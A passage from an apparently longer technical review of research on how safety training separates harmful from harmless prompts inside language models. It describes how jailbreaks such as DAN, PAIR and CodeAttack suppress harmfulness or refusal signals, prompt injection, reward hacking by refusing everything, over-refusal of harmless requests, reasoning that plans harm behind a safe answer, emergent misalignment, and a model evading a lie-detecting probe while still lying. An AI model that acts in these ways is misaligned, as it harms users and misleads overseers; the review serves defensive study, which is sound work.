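Its minimum is one minus the total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two distributions give to any set of replies. It reaches this minimum only when σ(r) is 1 for every reply that is more common among the preferred replies and 0 for every reply that is less common among them. Under KTO, the optimal σ(r) therefore doesn't depend on how much more common a reply is.

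Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses only the difference between the rewards of the two replies in a pair:

loss = −E[log σ(r_preferred − r_rejected)]

This expression can't be split into a separate average for each kind of reply. Haldar and colleagues show that it corresponds to a different divergence. According to Paper Notes' summary of *LLM Safety Alignment is Divergence Estimation in Disguise*, that divergence levels off when the distributions are already far apart, which would explain why DPO separates prompts less than the other methods.

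### Why this sorts the prompts

None of these losses includes a label for whether the prompt is harmful. The label comes in through the replies. When BCO reaches its lowest loss, the model's probabilities satisfy

π(y | x) ∝ π_ref(y | x) · (p₊/p₋)^(1/β)

Suppose a model refuses 20% of all requests, harmful or not, and β is 1. In compliance–refusal data, every prompt comes with one refusal and one compliant reply. The refusal is preferred for harmful prompts and the compliant reply for harmless ones. If the labels are 90% reliable, the right kind of reply is nine times as common among preferred replies as among rejected ones. For harmful prompts, training multiplies the weight of refusal by 9, from 0.2 to 1.8, and divides the weight of compliance by 9, from 0.8 to 0.09, so the model refuses 95% of the time. For harmless prompts, the same calculation gives a refusal rate of 0.3%.

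Ordinary preference data often pair two compliant replies to a harmless prompt, one better written than the other. If refusals are equally common among preferred and rejected replies to harmless prompts, training leaves the refusal rate for those prompts at 20%. The last column of the table shows what share of refused prompts would be harmful if half of all prompts were harmful.

| Training data | Refuses harmful prompts | Refuses harmless prompts | Prompts labelled correctly |
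|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 50% |
| Ordinary preferences | 95% | 20% | 88% |
| Compliance–refusal pairs | 95% | 0.3% | 97% |

Haldar and colleagues prove a general version of this result. For methods that make a reply more likely the more it is preferred, the trained model's behaviour identifies whether a prompt is safe or harmful better than chance, and training on compliance–refusal data does at least as well as training on ordinary preferences. In their slides, they describe training as implicitly classifying prompts by safety. Paper Notes gives a Bhattacharyya distance between safe and harmful prompts of 9.19 for a small Qwen2.5 model trained on compliance–refusal data and 3.34 for the same model trained on ordinary preferences. For a Llama 3.2 model, the two distances were closer to each other, at 5.75 and 4.53.

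The proof is about replies, and applying it to representations takes another step. A refusal and a helpful answer usually start with different words, so the last-layer representation just before the reply has to differ between harmful and harmless prompts. This supports the view that training separates what the loss requires the network to distinguish. But it doesn't determine how far apart the prompts end up, or whether earlier layers separate them at all.

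### Separation and resistance to attack

Haldar, Mei and colleagues (2026), in *f-GRPO and Beyond*, measured the separation between safe and harmful prompts in Qwen2.5 base models before and after training on compliance–refusal data. They took the last-layer representation of each prompt's final token, projected it onto two principal components and calculated the Bhattacharyya distance between the safe and harmful clusters. The table gives results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The last two columns show how often attacks succeeded, first with harmful prompts that an algorithm had optimised to defeat safeguards and then with prompts from the SALAD collection.

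| Training method | Separation | Optimised attacks | SALAD attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 4.62 | 62% | 67% |
| DPO | 5.77 | 37% | 79% |
| KTO | 5.99 | 21% | 68% |
| BCO | 8.53 | 14% | 45% |

GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several replies to a prompt and reinforces those with above-average rewards. Here the rewards came from a second model trained on human preferences.

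Before safety training, the separation was 2.48. If the clusters are bell-shaped, that limits the best classifier's error to about 4%, so safety training widened a distinction that the base model already largely had.

The researchers trained 22 versions of this model, most of them with new methods derived from other divergences. Across all 22, separation and the success rate of SALAD attacks correlate at −0.75. Paper Notes reports −0.82 for the 2025 study. The link is strong but has clear exceptions. Two of the new reinforcement-learning versions had almost the same separation, 6.31 and 6.44, but SALAD attacks succeeded 17% of the time against one and 70% against the other. The attacks succeeded 30% of the time against the version with the widest separation, 18.04, which is more often than against several versions with narrower separation.

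GRPO reduced the separation from 1.16 to 0.66 in the smaller model, which has 1.5 billion parameters. This model refused to explain how recycling could reduce a carbon footprint. The theory predicts little separation in a model that refuses every prompt, because its replies don't depend on whether the prompt is harmful. But this model did not refuse everything, since optimised attacks succeeded against it 98% of the time.

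The projection onto two components can exaggerate how much training changed, because it keeps only the directions with the most variation. Suppose harmful and harmless prompts average +1 and −1 along one direction, with a spread of 0.25, while topic and style vary along two other directions with a spread of 2. The projection keeps topic and style, so the measured distance between the groups, in units of their spread, is 0. If training then triples every value along the harmfulness direction, that direction has the most variation and the measured distance rises to 8. In the full space the distance is 8 both before and after training, because the spread triples along with the gap between the averages.

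### Harmfulness and refusal at different tokens

Haldar and colleagues' measurement is also ambiguous. The final token of a prompt comes immediately before the reply, so its representation may reflect what the model is about to do as well as what the user asked.

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues found that a single direction controls refusal in chat models. According to *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (Zhao, Huang and colleagues, 2025), researchers often assumed that this direction also represents harmfulness and used it to predict whether a prompt is harmful.

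Chat software adds a few tokens after the user's request to mark the start of the assistant's turn. Zhao and colleagues compared a model's representations at the last token of the request and the last token of the whole input, using harmful and harmless requests that the model refused or complied with. At the end of the request, the representations grouped mainly by harmfulness, so harmless requests that the model would refuse lay with other harmless requests. At the end of the input, they grouped mainly by refusal. The researchers computed a harmfulness direction from the earlier position and a refusal direction from the later one.

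They then steered the model along each direction in a test called reply inversion. In this test, they followed the request with a question about whether it was harmful, to be answered "Certainly" or "No". This reverses the usual link between harmfulness and refusal, because the model should now answer with an agreeable word when it recognises harm. Steering along a direction that only triggers refusal should produce "No", while steering along one that makes the request seem harmful should produce "Certainly".

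Steering along the harmfulness direction led models to treat harmless instructions as harmful. Zhao and colleagues report that steering along the refusal direction tended to produce refusals without reversing the model's judgement. This is better evidence for two concepts than a low cosine between the directions, because each direction had its own effect. But the models were told to choose between two words, and one of them, "No", is also a natural way to begin a refusal. When asked what would happen without that instruction, Zhao and colleagues replied that refusal steering gave mixed results, and that some responses ignored the question and declined to help. The test therefore shows that refusal steering doesn't make requests seem harmful, but it can't show that the model's judgement is unaffected.

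Two further results suggest that harmfulness and refusal can vary separately in practice. A model may refuse an instruction that it internally represents as harmless. When Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models to accept harmful instructions, their internal representations of harmfulness hardly changed. The researchers used these representations to build a detector, Latent Guard, which matched or outperformed Llama Guard 3 8B, a separate model trained to flag unsafe content, across several jailbreak methods.

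Resistance to fine-tuning doesn't guarantee resistance to every attack. *HARC* (2026) also finds separable directions for harmfulness and refusal, but reports that jailbreaks succeed by suppressing both before the model starts to reply. Such an attack could weaken the signal that a detector like Latent Guard relies on.

Given these findings, the rise in separation from 2.48 to 8.53 under BCO could largely reflect a stronger refusal signal, with little change in how the model represents harm. BCO rewards the right reply, and the measurement comes from the position where refusal is most visible. Repeating the measurement at the last token of the request would test this explanation.

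### The dispute over safety subspaces

*Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct* (Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues, 2025) seems to contradict all of this. The study covered five Llama and Qwen models with 1 to 7 billion parameters and found no set of directions, in the weights or activations, that is specific to safety.

Most of their experiments concern weights. They subtracted a base model's weights from those of its safety-trained version and used a singular value decomposition to find the main directions of the change. They then fine-tuned the safety-trained model on mathematics problems or on harmful replies, and kept only the part of each new change that lay along those directions. The directions mattered more than random ones, but they increased mathematical accuracy after training on mathematics and harmfulness after training on harmful replies.

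In another experiment, 20% of the fine-tuning data was harmful and the rest was mathematics. Removing the main safety-training directions from the resulting weight change made the model less harmful but also worse at mathematics. This is good evidence against defences that try to filter harmful learning out of a weight change. It is weak evidence about whether harmful and harmless prompts are separable, because a narrow distinction in the activations can depend on weights that also do many other things.

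The last experiment does concern activations. Ponkshe and colleagues recorded representations of the last generated token for 5,000 prompts each from MATH, a set of mathematics problems, and from BeaverTails and ToxiGen, two collections of harmful text. For each collection, they found the main directions that account for a chosen share of the total squared size of the representations. They compared two collections with a measure called mode subspace overlap:

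overlap = ‖Q₁ᵀQ₂‖² / min(k₁, k₂)

The k₁ columns of Q₁ and the k₂ columns of Q₂ are the main directions of the two collections. Directions within a collection are at right angles to each other. The overlap is 1 if one set of directions lies entirely within the span of the other, and 0 if every direction in one set is at right angles to every direction in the other.

All pairs of collections overlapped more than random directions would. In some models, the mathematics problems overlapped more with a harmful collection than the two harmful collections did with each other. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that models process safe and unsafe prompts through shared representations and that safety is not linearly separable.

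The first half of that conclusion follows from the data, but the second does not. The clusters of "kill" requests at 10c − 0.5u and 10c + 0.5u are a counterexample. Each cluster's strongest direction is almost exactly c, so the overlap is 0.99, yet a linear classifier sorts nearly all the requests correctly. Subtracting each cluster's average first would not fix this, because two clusters of the same shape then have an overlap of exactly 1 however far apart they are.

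The prompts are mathematics problems and harmful questions, which differ so much in vocabulary that a classifier that only counts words should separate them easily. A measure that finds heavy overlap between them therefore isn't testing whether a classifier can tell them apart.

The two sides therefore measure different things:

| Study | Measured in | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Haldar and colleagues | Activations at the last prompt token | Distance between clusters relative to their spread |
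| Zhao and colleagues | Activations at two prompt tokens | Clusters, and the effects of single directions |
| Ponkshe and colleagues, main experiments | Weights | Main directions of change |
| Ponkshe and colleagues, last experiment | Activations at the last generated token | Main directions of variation, ignoring cluster averages |

Both sets of results can be true, because harmful and harmless requests can share nearly all the directions in which they vary and still differ along a narrow one. This roughly fits the prediction that related concepts stay close. *Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation* starts from the premise that harmful and safe queries are typically linearly separable, and notes that attackers exploit this by shifting harmful queries towards the safe side. Ponkshe and colleagues do rule out the stronger claim that safety has a large region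 of its own, which engineers could protect or remove without affecting anything else.

### Models that reason before they answer

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they give a final answer. In *Towards Mitigating Deceptive Safety Alignment in Large Reasoning Models*, Zhou, Zare Zade and colleagues (2026) found that one can be safe while the other is not. For example, a model may plan how to carry out a harmful request in its steps and then refuse the request in its answer. The researchers argue that this happens because training usually rewards only the final answer.

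To look for a cause inside the models, they compared 300 benign prompts with 300 harmful ones at the markers that open the reasoning and the answer. They projected the last-layer representations onto two principal components and measured the distance between the average benign prompt and the average harmful one. The last column shows how often the reasoning and the answer disagreed about safety on StrongReject, a set of 313 harmful prompts.

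| Model | Distance before reasoning | Distance before answer | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 Llama 8B | 18.6 | 49.6 | 24% |
| DeepSeek R1 Qwen 14B | 8.5 | 59.1 | 26% |
| GPT-oss-20B | 15.2 | 64.1 | 0% |

In all three models, the benign and harmful prompts lay much further apart at the answer marker. The cosine similarity between them, computed without any projection, showed the same pattern in deeper layers.

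However, the measurements compare a model that is about to reason with one that has to answer at once, so they don't show what happens during reasoning. The first position comes before the model has written any reasoning. For the second, the researchers inserted the answer marker directly after the reasoning marker, which made the model skip its reasoning.

Reasoning can open with similar words whether or not the request is harmful, but an answer usually has to open with either help or a refusal. If representations separate requests that call for different next words, the gap between harmful and harmless requests should be wider at the answer marker. That gap may reflect refusal more than harmfulness, as in Zhao and colleagues' experiments. The model could still represent harm clearly at the end of the user's request, where Zhou and colleagues did not measure.

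The distances also leave out the spread within each group. Zhou and colleagues fitted a single projection to all four groups of points, so the projection can hide a distinction at the reasoning marker if the groups at the answer marker vary most.

The size of the gap also doesn't explain why reasoning and answers disagree. GPT-oss-20B has a gap as large as those of the DeepSeek models, but its reasoning and answers never disagreed on StrongReject. An obvious possible explanation is the way each model was trained to reason.

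Disagreement between the safety of the reasoning and the safety of the answer increased sharply when an attacker supplied the first words of the reasoning. In an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model from DeepSeek, disagreement rose from 3% to 33%, mostly because the reasoning became unsafe while many answers stayed safe.

### Harmless requests that look harmful

Most of these studies use harmful and harmless prompts that are easy to tell apart. Over-refusal involves harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones, such as the question about killing a Python process. A large distance between typical safe and harmful prompts is weak evidence of where these similar prompts lie.

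Suppose one number represents violent wording and another harmfulness. A request for a bread recipe is at (0, 0), a question about killing a computer process is at (1, 0), and a question about killing a person is at (1, 1). If the training examples include only bread and person requests, the difference between their averages is (1, 1), which mixes wording with harm. Adding the two numbers gives a score of 0 for bread, 1 for process and 2 for person. A threshold halfway between bread and person is 1, the same as the process question's score, so a little noise would make the model refuse that question half the time.

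Stretching the space along this direction doesn't remove the error. If training doubles every score, the threshold and the process question's score both become 2. Raising the threshold reduces false refusals but also brings the model closer to answering the harmful question. Training has to change the direction instead. Comparing process requests with person requests gives the direction (0, 1), along which the process request scores 0, the same as the bread request, and the person request scores 1.

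This account treats over-refusal as a failure to separate harm from wording, but that failure can occur at two stages. The model may represent the harmless request as harmful, or it may represent the request correctly and refuse anyway because something else, such as a violent verb, triggers the refusal.

There is evidence for both. The probes in *False Sense of Security* gave false alarms, as the example predicts for the first stage. But the models themselves usually judged prompts correctly when asked directly, and in GPT-OSS the harmfulness and refusal directions are nearly at right angles. Zhao and colleagues also found that models refuse some requests they internally treat as harmless. Together, these results suggest that much over-refusal arises at the second stage, after the model has distinguished harmful from harmless requests.

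If so, a system could consult the harmfulness signal before it accepts a refusal. Zhao and colleagues propose Latent Guard partly for this purpose. This check would help with wrongly refused requests that the model represents as harmless, but not with those it represents as harmful. To find out how common each kind is, researchers could measure each wrongly refused request at both token positions and compare it with a matched harmful request and a harmless one that the model answers.

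Training can also move these requests, although behaviour alone doesn't reveal at which stage. Zhou and colleagues compared several training methods on XSTest and on OR-Bench-hard, a set of about 1,000 harmless requests that models tend to refuse. Three of the methods used the same 2,000 training prompts, half of them harmful and half harmless but likely to trigger a refusal:

- SafePath trains the model on example outputs.
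- RECAP uses reinforcement learning and rewards the final answer.
- SARA, the researchers' own method, also rewards reasoning that recognises a harmful request early.

The table shows the share of harmless requests that each model answered.

| Method | Qwen3 8B, OR-Bench | Qwen3 8B, XSTest | Qwen2 14B, OR-Bench | Qwen2 14B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 68% | 66% | 98% | 93% |
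| SafePath | 75% | 71% | 66% | 62% |
| RECAP | 67% | 76% | 100% | 93% |
| SARA | 91% | 88% | 97% | 94% |

The prompts were the same, so the differences must come from how each method used them. SafePath made the 14B model refuse about a third of the requests in both benchmarks, so including harmless lookalikes in the training data was not enough to prevent over-refusal. In *Safety for Whom?*, by contrast, pairs on the same topic sharply reduced false refusals.

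SARA's gain in the 8B model fits the idea that learning to recognise harm explicitly makes a model less dependent on surface wording. But SARA also rewards answers that don't refuse harmless prompts, which could produce much of the improvement by itself. The 14B model had little over-refusal to begin with, so its results can't distinguish between these explanations. Zhou and colleagues did not measure where the model represented borderline requests after training, so SARA may have moved them away from harmful ones or only weakened the link between violent wording and refusal.

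## Whether wider separation makes a model safer

Across Haldar and colleagues' 22 training methods, models with a wider gap between harmful and harmless prompts usually resisted attacks better. This correlation doesn't show that the gap caused the resistance, since the wider gap could be a side effect of learning to refuse.

A better test is to widen the gap deliberately and then measure how the model behaves. The measurements must include how many harmless requests the model refuses and which abilities it loses, because a wider gap can make over-refusal worse. In the earlier example, the first number measures violent wording and the second measures harm. The bread request is at (0, 0), the process question at (1, 0) and the person question at (1, 1). A method that rewards distance between the bread request and the person question can succeed by tripling the first number. This moves the person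 question to (3, 1) and increases its distance from the bread request from 1.4 to 3.2. But it also moves the harmless process question to (3, 0), which is 90% of the way along the line from the bread request to the person question, which the model should refuse. Before the change, the process question was halfway along that line.

### The same losses with different training data

Haldar and colleagues' experiments include a partly controlled comparison. They built losses from six divergences and used each loss in three ways. Supervised training learns from labelled pairs of refusals and compliant replies. On-policy training has the model write its own replies, which a second model scores. Hybrid training combines the two:

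loss = λ × supervised loss + (1 − λ) × on-policy loss, with λ = ½

The table shows the 7-billion-parameter model's results, averaged over the six divergences. The last column is the score on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows instructions.

| Training | Separation | Optimised attacks | SALAD attacks | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 12.2 | 10% | 36% | 54% |
| Hybrid | 13.3 | 8% | 31% | 54% |
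| On-policy | 5.1 | 33% | 58% | 46% |

On-policy training separated the prompts least and gave the worst results in every column. Haldar and colleagues attribute this to reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without doing what its trainers intended, for example by refusing everything. The on-policy models were also not trained on the labelled pairs, so they differ from the others in training data as well as in separation.

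Results for the losses based on Pearson χ² divergence make it doubtful that separation is the main cause of greater safety. Separation was 17.3 with supervised training, 12.5 with hybrid training and 6.3 with on-policy training, yet SALAD attacks succeeded at almost the same rate (16%, 15% and 17%). The on-policy model may have matched the others partly by refusing more, since its IFEval score was 44%, against 55% for the other two. Within each type of training, wider separation still correlated with fewer successful SALAD attacks (−0.88, −0.59 and −0.62), but each correlation is based on only six models.

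### Harmful requests in other languages

How well a model separates harmful from harmless prompts can vary by language. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Representation-Space Separability* (ICML 2026) reports that harmful prompts lie closer to harmless ones in languages with little training text than in English, and that this shortfall in separation correlates strongly with how often attacks succeed.

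The paper's training method, SMO, computes this shortfall for each example and trains the model to reduce it. For instance, if a harmful prompt lies 4 units from the harmless ones in English but its translation lies only 1.5 units away, the shortfall is 2.5. In Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, SMO cut attack success in low-resource languages to near zero, and often to zero, while general multilingual performance stayed strong.

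This is better evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the separation and the attacks then failed. But a near-zero attack success rate is hard to interpret without knowing how often the model refuses harmless requests, since a model that refused everything in a language would also score zero. Poor comprehension could also explain the original correlation, because a model that understands little of a language would both separate prompts in that language badly and refuse unreliably. It could also explain the large differences that *The Hidden Space of Safety* (2025) found between high- and low-resource languages in the representations of seven models.

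Training can also widen separation without aiming to. *MPO* (2025) trains on the reward gap, which measures how strongly a model favours a safe reply over an unsafe one. After this training, safe and unsafe replies in Swahili were easier to distinguish in a plot of the model's representations. *Align Once, Benefit Multilingually* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) takes a third approach, training the representations of different languages to point the same way. This could extend the distinctions a model already draws in English to low-resource languages. Researchers could test whether separation itself matters by giving two groups of languages the same refusal training and widening the separation in only one group.

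### Defences that push representations apart

Some defences work on the representations directly. Simko, Schölkopf and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Large Language Model Safety with Contrastive Representation Learning*, used a triplet loss, a form of contrastive loss that compares an anchor a with a positive example p and a negative example n:

loss = max(0, d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m)

Here d is a distance and m a margin. The loss reaches zero once the negative is at least m further from the anchor than the positive is. Simko and colleagues used two versions. Let h be an example's representation in the original model, h′ its representation in the model being trained, and c the average h′ of the harmful examples in the batch:

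- Harmful examples: max(0, d(h′, c) − d(h′, h) + 1500). This gathers harmful examples together and moves them away from where they used to be.
- Harmless examples: max(0, d(h′, h) − d(h′, c) + 500). This keeps harmless examples near their old positions and away from the harmful ones.

A third term penalises changes to the model's next-token probabilities on harmless text. The researchers trained on 10,000 harmless and 10,000 harmful examples. In one variant, they also trained an attack module inside the network to make the model comply. The resulting harmful representations looked more like harmless ones and served as hard negatives.

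The table gives results for Llama 3 8B. Circuit breakers and RepBend are earlier defences that also move harmful representations away from their original positions. An embedding attack changes the vectors that enter the model's first layer, so the attacker needs access to the model itself. The last column shows the share of school mathematics problems the model solved.

| Model | Optimised prompts | Embedding attacks | Mathematics |
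|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 40% | 90% | 75% |
| Circuit breakers | 4% | 29% | 75% |
| RepBend | 6% | 39% | 49% |
| Triplet loss | 0% | 12% | 74% |
| Triplet loss and attack module | 2.5% | 5% | 75% |

These attack rates come from a judge that scores how harmful a whole reply is. A second judge counted 66% of embedding attacks on the triplet model as successful, and 76% with the attack module. According to Simko and colleagues, that second judge tends to classify a reply by its opening words, even when the rest is nonsense.

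Simko and colleagues also trained a model without the loss term that pushes harmless examples away from harmful ones. Embedding attacks succeeded on 3 of 41 harmful tasks without the term and 5 of 41 with it. Attacks that used an algorithm to optimise the prompt succeeded 1.4% of the time without the term and 0% with it. The researchers consider the term important, mainly because the model trained with it treated translated and oddly capitalised prompts a little more consistently (0.80 against 0.78, where 1 is perfect). On these numbers, the term added very little protection. Training without it probably still widens the gap, because the loss still moves the harmful examples while its other terms hold the harmless ones in place, so the comparison tests the effect of this one term rather than of separation itself.

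*Enhancing Safety of Large Language Models via Embedding Space Separation* also increases the distance between harmful and safe prompts while limiting changes on harmless ones. It reports that several open models became much safer and kept comparable general abilities. With a wider gap, an attack must move a harmful prompt further to succeed, but this helps only if training doesn't also increase how far the attack moves it. Suppose a harmful prompt is 1 unit from the boundary with safe prompts, and rewording moves it 1.5 units towards that boundary. If training doubles every distance, the boundary is 2 units away, but the same rewording moves the prompt 3 units and still succeeds.

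### Separating instructions from data

The best causal evidence for separation concerns a different distinction, between instructions a model should follow and text it should only process. Assistants that read emails or web pages are vulnerable to prompt injection, in which someone hides an instruction in the text being processed. An ordinary model gives a token the same embedding (its initial vector) whether it comes from the user's instruction or from an email.

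Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues (2025), in *ASIDE*, changed this by rotating the embeddings of all data tokens. The rotation takes the numbers in pairs and turns each pair by 90 degrees:

(x₁, x₂) → (−x₂, x₁)

The length stays the same, and the dot product of the old and new pairs is −x₁x₂ + x₂x₁ = 0, so every token's data version is at right angles to its instruction version. The method adds no weights, but the surrounding software has to mark which text is data.

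The researchers fine-tuned six base models on about 52,000 ordinary instruction-following examples, without safety training. They compared ASIDE with an ordinary design that put special markers around the data, and with ISE, an earlier method that adds a learned vector to every data token. The table shows how often hidden instructions succeeded, averaged over the six models.

| Test | Ordinary | ISE | ASIDE |
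|---|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 15% | 12% | 5% |
| BIPIA, code | 15% | 15% | 9% |
| StruQ, in distribution | 46% | 46% | 28% |
| StruQ, out of distribution | 45% | 51% | 36% |

ASIDE models were about as useful as ordinary ones. In the last row, nearly all of ASIDE's advantage came from Qwen3 8B and Mistral 7B, and the average for the other four models hardly changed. When the user was the attacker, ASIDE lowered the attack success rate by about 9 percentage points on two benchmarks and by 3 on another, and made no difference on a fourth.

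Linear probes suggest why ISE did so little. In Llama 3.1 8B, both ISE and ASIDE separated instructions from data perfectly at the first layer. ISE's separation fell to roughly the ordinary model's level in later layers, while ASIDE kept the highest separation throughout.

Zverev and colleagues then took a trained ASIDE model and switched the hidden instruction's embeddings from the data version to the instruction version. The model followed the hidden instruction almost twice as often. The weights and words were the same, so the embeddings must have caused the difference. This shows that the model uses the difference between data and instruction embeddings, but it doesn't show that a larger distance between them is better. Training models with rotations of 30, 60 and 90 degrees would test that.

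The method is also hard to apply to harmful requests, because no program can label them in advance the way an email program can label text that came from an email.

### Distinctions that a model does not use

Widening a distinction does little if the model's behaviour hardly depends on it. Suppose a model refuses when the following score reaches 1:

score = 0.1 × harmfulness signal + refusal signal

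For a harmful request, the harmfulness signal is 4 and the refusal signal is 2, so the score is 2.4. A jailbreak that removes the refusal signal lowers the score to 0.4, and the model complies. Doubling the harmfulness signal raises the score only to 0.8, so the model still complies. Raising the signal's weight from 0.1 to 0.5 instead brings the score to 2 without wider separation, and the model refuses again.

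Some models that researchers have made unsafe still recognise harmful requests while they comply, as Zhao and colleagues found after fine-tuning. *HARC* reports a related pattern in jailbreaks, which it measured along the harmfulness and refusal directions in a late layer of Llama 3.1 8B:

| Jailbreak | How it works | Harmfulness signal | Refusal signal |
|---|---|---|---|
| DAN | Asks the model to play an unrestricted character | Present | Suppressed |
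| PAIR | Has another model reword the request | Suppressed | Present |
| CodeAttack | Hides the request in a coding task | Suppressed | Suppressed |

Only CodeAttack makes a harmful request look harmless in both the harmfulness signal and the refusal signal. With DAN, the model complies although the harmfulness signal is present. With PAIR, it complies although the refusal signal is present, so even that signal doesn't guarantee a refusal.

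The harmfulness signal also returned once the model began its reply. Replies to DAN and PAIR prompts lay close to other harmful replies, but replies to CodeAttack showed a weaker signal. *HARC* concludes that the model recognises harmful content as it writes it. The evidence for this is somewhat indirect, because the direction separates harmful replies from everyday ones and may partly reflect differences in topic. The researchers also measured each kind of reply at the token where its signal peaked.

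Behavioural tests can also look for a split between recognising danger and refusing to help. *Compositional Unalignment* (2026) audits models that take images as well as text, using an AI judge that scores recognition and refusal separately. The judge counts a reply that names the danger and then helps anyway as recognition without refusal, and a stock refusal that shows no understanding of the danger as refusal without recognition.

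### Tying recognition to refusal

*HARC* then tries to make the two signals rise together. Let p_harm be the cosine similarity between the request's last token and the harmfulness direction, and p_ref the cosine similarity between the last token of the input and the refusal direction. The loss is:

- Harmful prompts: max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)
- Harmless prompts: max(0, p_harm) + max(0, p_ref)

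The same loss applies to the average of the first 32 tokens of the reply. Two more terms train the model to refuse harmful requests and to keep its original behaviour on harmless ones.

If m is 0.5, a DAN prompt with p_harm at 0.5 and p_ref at 0 has a loss of 0.5, all of it from the missing refusal signal. Training therefore raises the refusal signal without changing the harmfulness signal. After training, the harmfulness and refusal directions were much more closely aligned in the layers the method targeted.

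*HARC*, which is named for coupling harmfulness with refusal, also separates harmful prompts from harmless ones. Its loss pushes harmful prompts up along both the harmfulness and refusal directions and keeps harmless prompts low, which widens the gap between them on both. Its success therefore can't show that coupling works better than separation.

The table gives the average success rate of four attacks and the share of harmless XSTest questions that each model refused.

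| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, attacks | Llama 3.1 8B, XSTest | Qwen2.5 7B, attacks | Qwen2.5 7B, XSTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 43% | 11% | 63% | 9% |
| Example refusals | 16% | 24% | 26% | 34% |
| DPO | 7% | 49% | 32% | 17% |
| Circuit breakers | 12% | 11% | 51% | 6% |
| RepBend | 8% | 88% | 2% | 100% |
| HARC | 9% | 4% | 13% | 3% |

Attack rates alone aren't enough to judge these methods. RepBend made Qwen the hardest model to attack, but it also made Qwen refuse every harmless question in the test and lowered its average score for general abilities from 71% to 46%. HARC was the only method that made both models much safer without increasing false refusals on XSTest, and it left their general abilities unchanged.

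The model trained on example refusals learned from the same data as HARC, so the data alone can't explain HARC's advantage. But that model was trained without the term that preserves behaviour on harmless prompts, so some of the difference in false refusals may come from that term instead of the coupling.

Coupling helped little against CodeAttack. HARC lowered the attack's success rate only from 35% to 29% in Llama and from 42% to 34% in Qwen. Even after training, the representations of CodeAttack prompts lay among those of harmless prompts. *HARC* explains that the method amplifies an existing harm signal, and these prompts have almost none. Connecting the harmfulness signal to refusal helps against DAN, but the model must first represent a CodeAttack request as harmful for that connection to help.

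The protection is also easy to remove for anyone who can retrain the model, since fine-tuning on roughly 160 harmful examples broke it. The researchers did not test attacks designed against HARC.

### When narrow training spreads

If training on one concept also changes its neighbours, keeping concepts further apart might stop unwanted effects from spreading. Emergent misalignment is a natural test case. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (Nadaf, 2026) describes the 2025 experiments by Betley and colleagues, who fine-tuned models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then praised dictators and recommended crimes in unrelated conversations. They gave misaligned answers 20% of the time on eight selected questions and 6% of the time on a broader set of 48. The effect largely disappeared when the training data presented the same code as material for a security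 course.

The two sets of training data contain almost the same code, written for different purposes, yet they lead to very different behaviour. The misalignment also spreads across topics that seem to have little in common. The link is probably the kind of character who would both write insecure code and praise dictators. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) found a "toxic persona" feature that most strongly controls the effect. Fine-tuning a misaligned model on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore its alignment.

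Nadaf looked for such a link in Qwen2.5 14B before any harmful fine-tuning. The model read the same replies twice, once after a description of the speaker as reckless and once after a description of the speaker as careful. The difference between the two readings gave four directions for each of four subjects, including code and sports. The directions for different subjects overlapped by 0.51 on average, compared with 0.0008 for random directions.

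Nadaf then removed these directions from the model's representations throughout fine-tuning. The share of misaligned replies fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. Adding the directions to a model that had not been fine-tuned made up to 45.4% of its replies misaligned. This is good evidence that what a model learns on one subject spreads to others through a shared representation. But removing the directions also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour it was being trained on, so it did not separate that behaviour from the broader misalignment.

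A second measurement counts against a simple explanation based on closeness. Nadaf calculated how far the first step of training on different texts would push the model towards misaligned answers:

| Training text | Cosine with the push towards misaligned answers |
|---|---|
| Random direction | 0.000003 |
| Insecure code | 0.019 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.023 |
| Insecure code with the link between prompt and reply destroyed | 0.032 |

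Harmless examples restored alignment in Wang and colleagues' experiments, whereas ordinary chat would be at least as dangerous as insecure code if closeness to misalignment determined the spread. Comparing the same code with and without the teaching purpose showed the expected difference, but it was only about 7% of the push the two had in common. The difference didn't carry over to behaviour, as the models trained on insecure code gave misaligned answers 1.8 to 5.2% of the time and those trained on the teaching version 4.5 to 8.0%. This model therefore did not reproduce the contrast that makes emergent misalignment a useful test.

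Other work has limited the spread in larger models. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) describes a 2025 method by Casademunt and colleagues that removes chosen directions during fine-tuning and restores them afterwards. The method cut emergent misalignment about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold in a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. These interventions block a shared direction during training, so they don't test whether moving the narrow and broad behaviours further apart would also limit the spread.

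### Training against a probe

Developers could also use a probe as part of the training signal, for example by penalising the model whenever a lie-detecting probe flags a reply. Suppose the model represents each reply as two numbers, and the probe reads only the first. Honest replies are at (0, 0) and lies at (2, 0), with a spread of 0.5, so the probe separates them with a d′ of 4. The model can avoid the penalty by becoming honest, or by continuing to lie but representing lies at (0, 2). In the second case, the old probe can no longer distinguish lies from honest replies, although a newly fitted probe would still separate them with a d′ of 4.

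Training that rewards wider separation has a similar weakness, because it can increase the separation a probe measures without moving the concepts further apart. Suppose two concepts are 4 spreads apart along a line that lies 60 degrees from the probe's direction. The probe measures a separation of 4 × cos 60° = 2. If training only rotates the representations so that this line matches the probe's direction, the measured separation doubles to 4, though the concepts are still 4 spreads apart.

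Both defences above allow for such changes. HARC recalculates its directions every 200 steps because fine-tuning gradually makes the old ones inaccurate. Each update mixes 30% of the new direction with 70% of the previous one. Simko and colleagues keep retraining their attack module as the model changes. These updates help each method track the model's changing representations, but they don't show whether the separation has grown.

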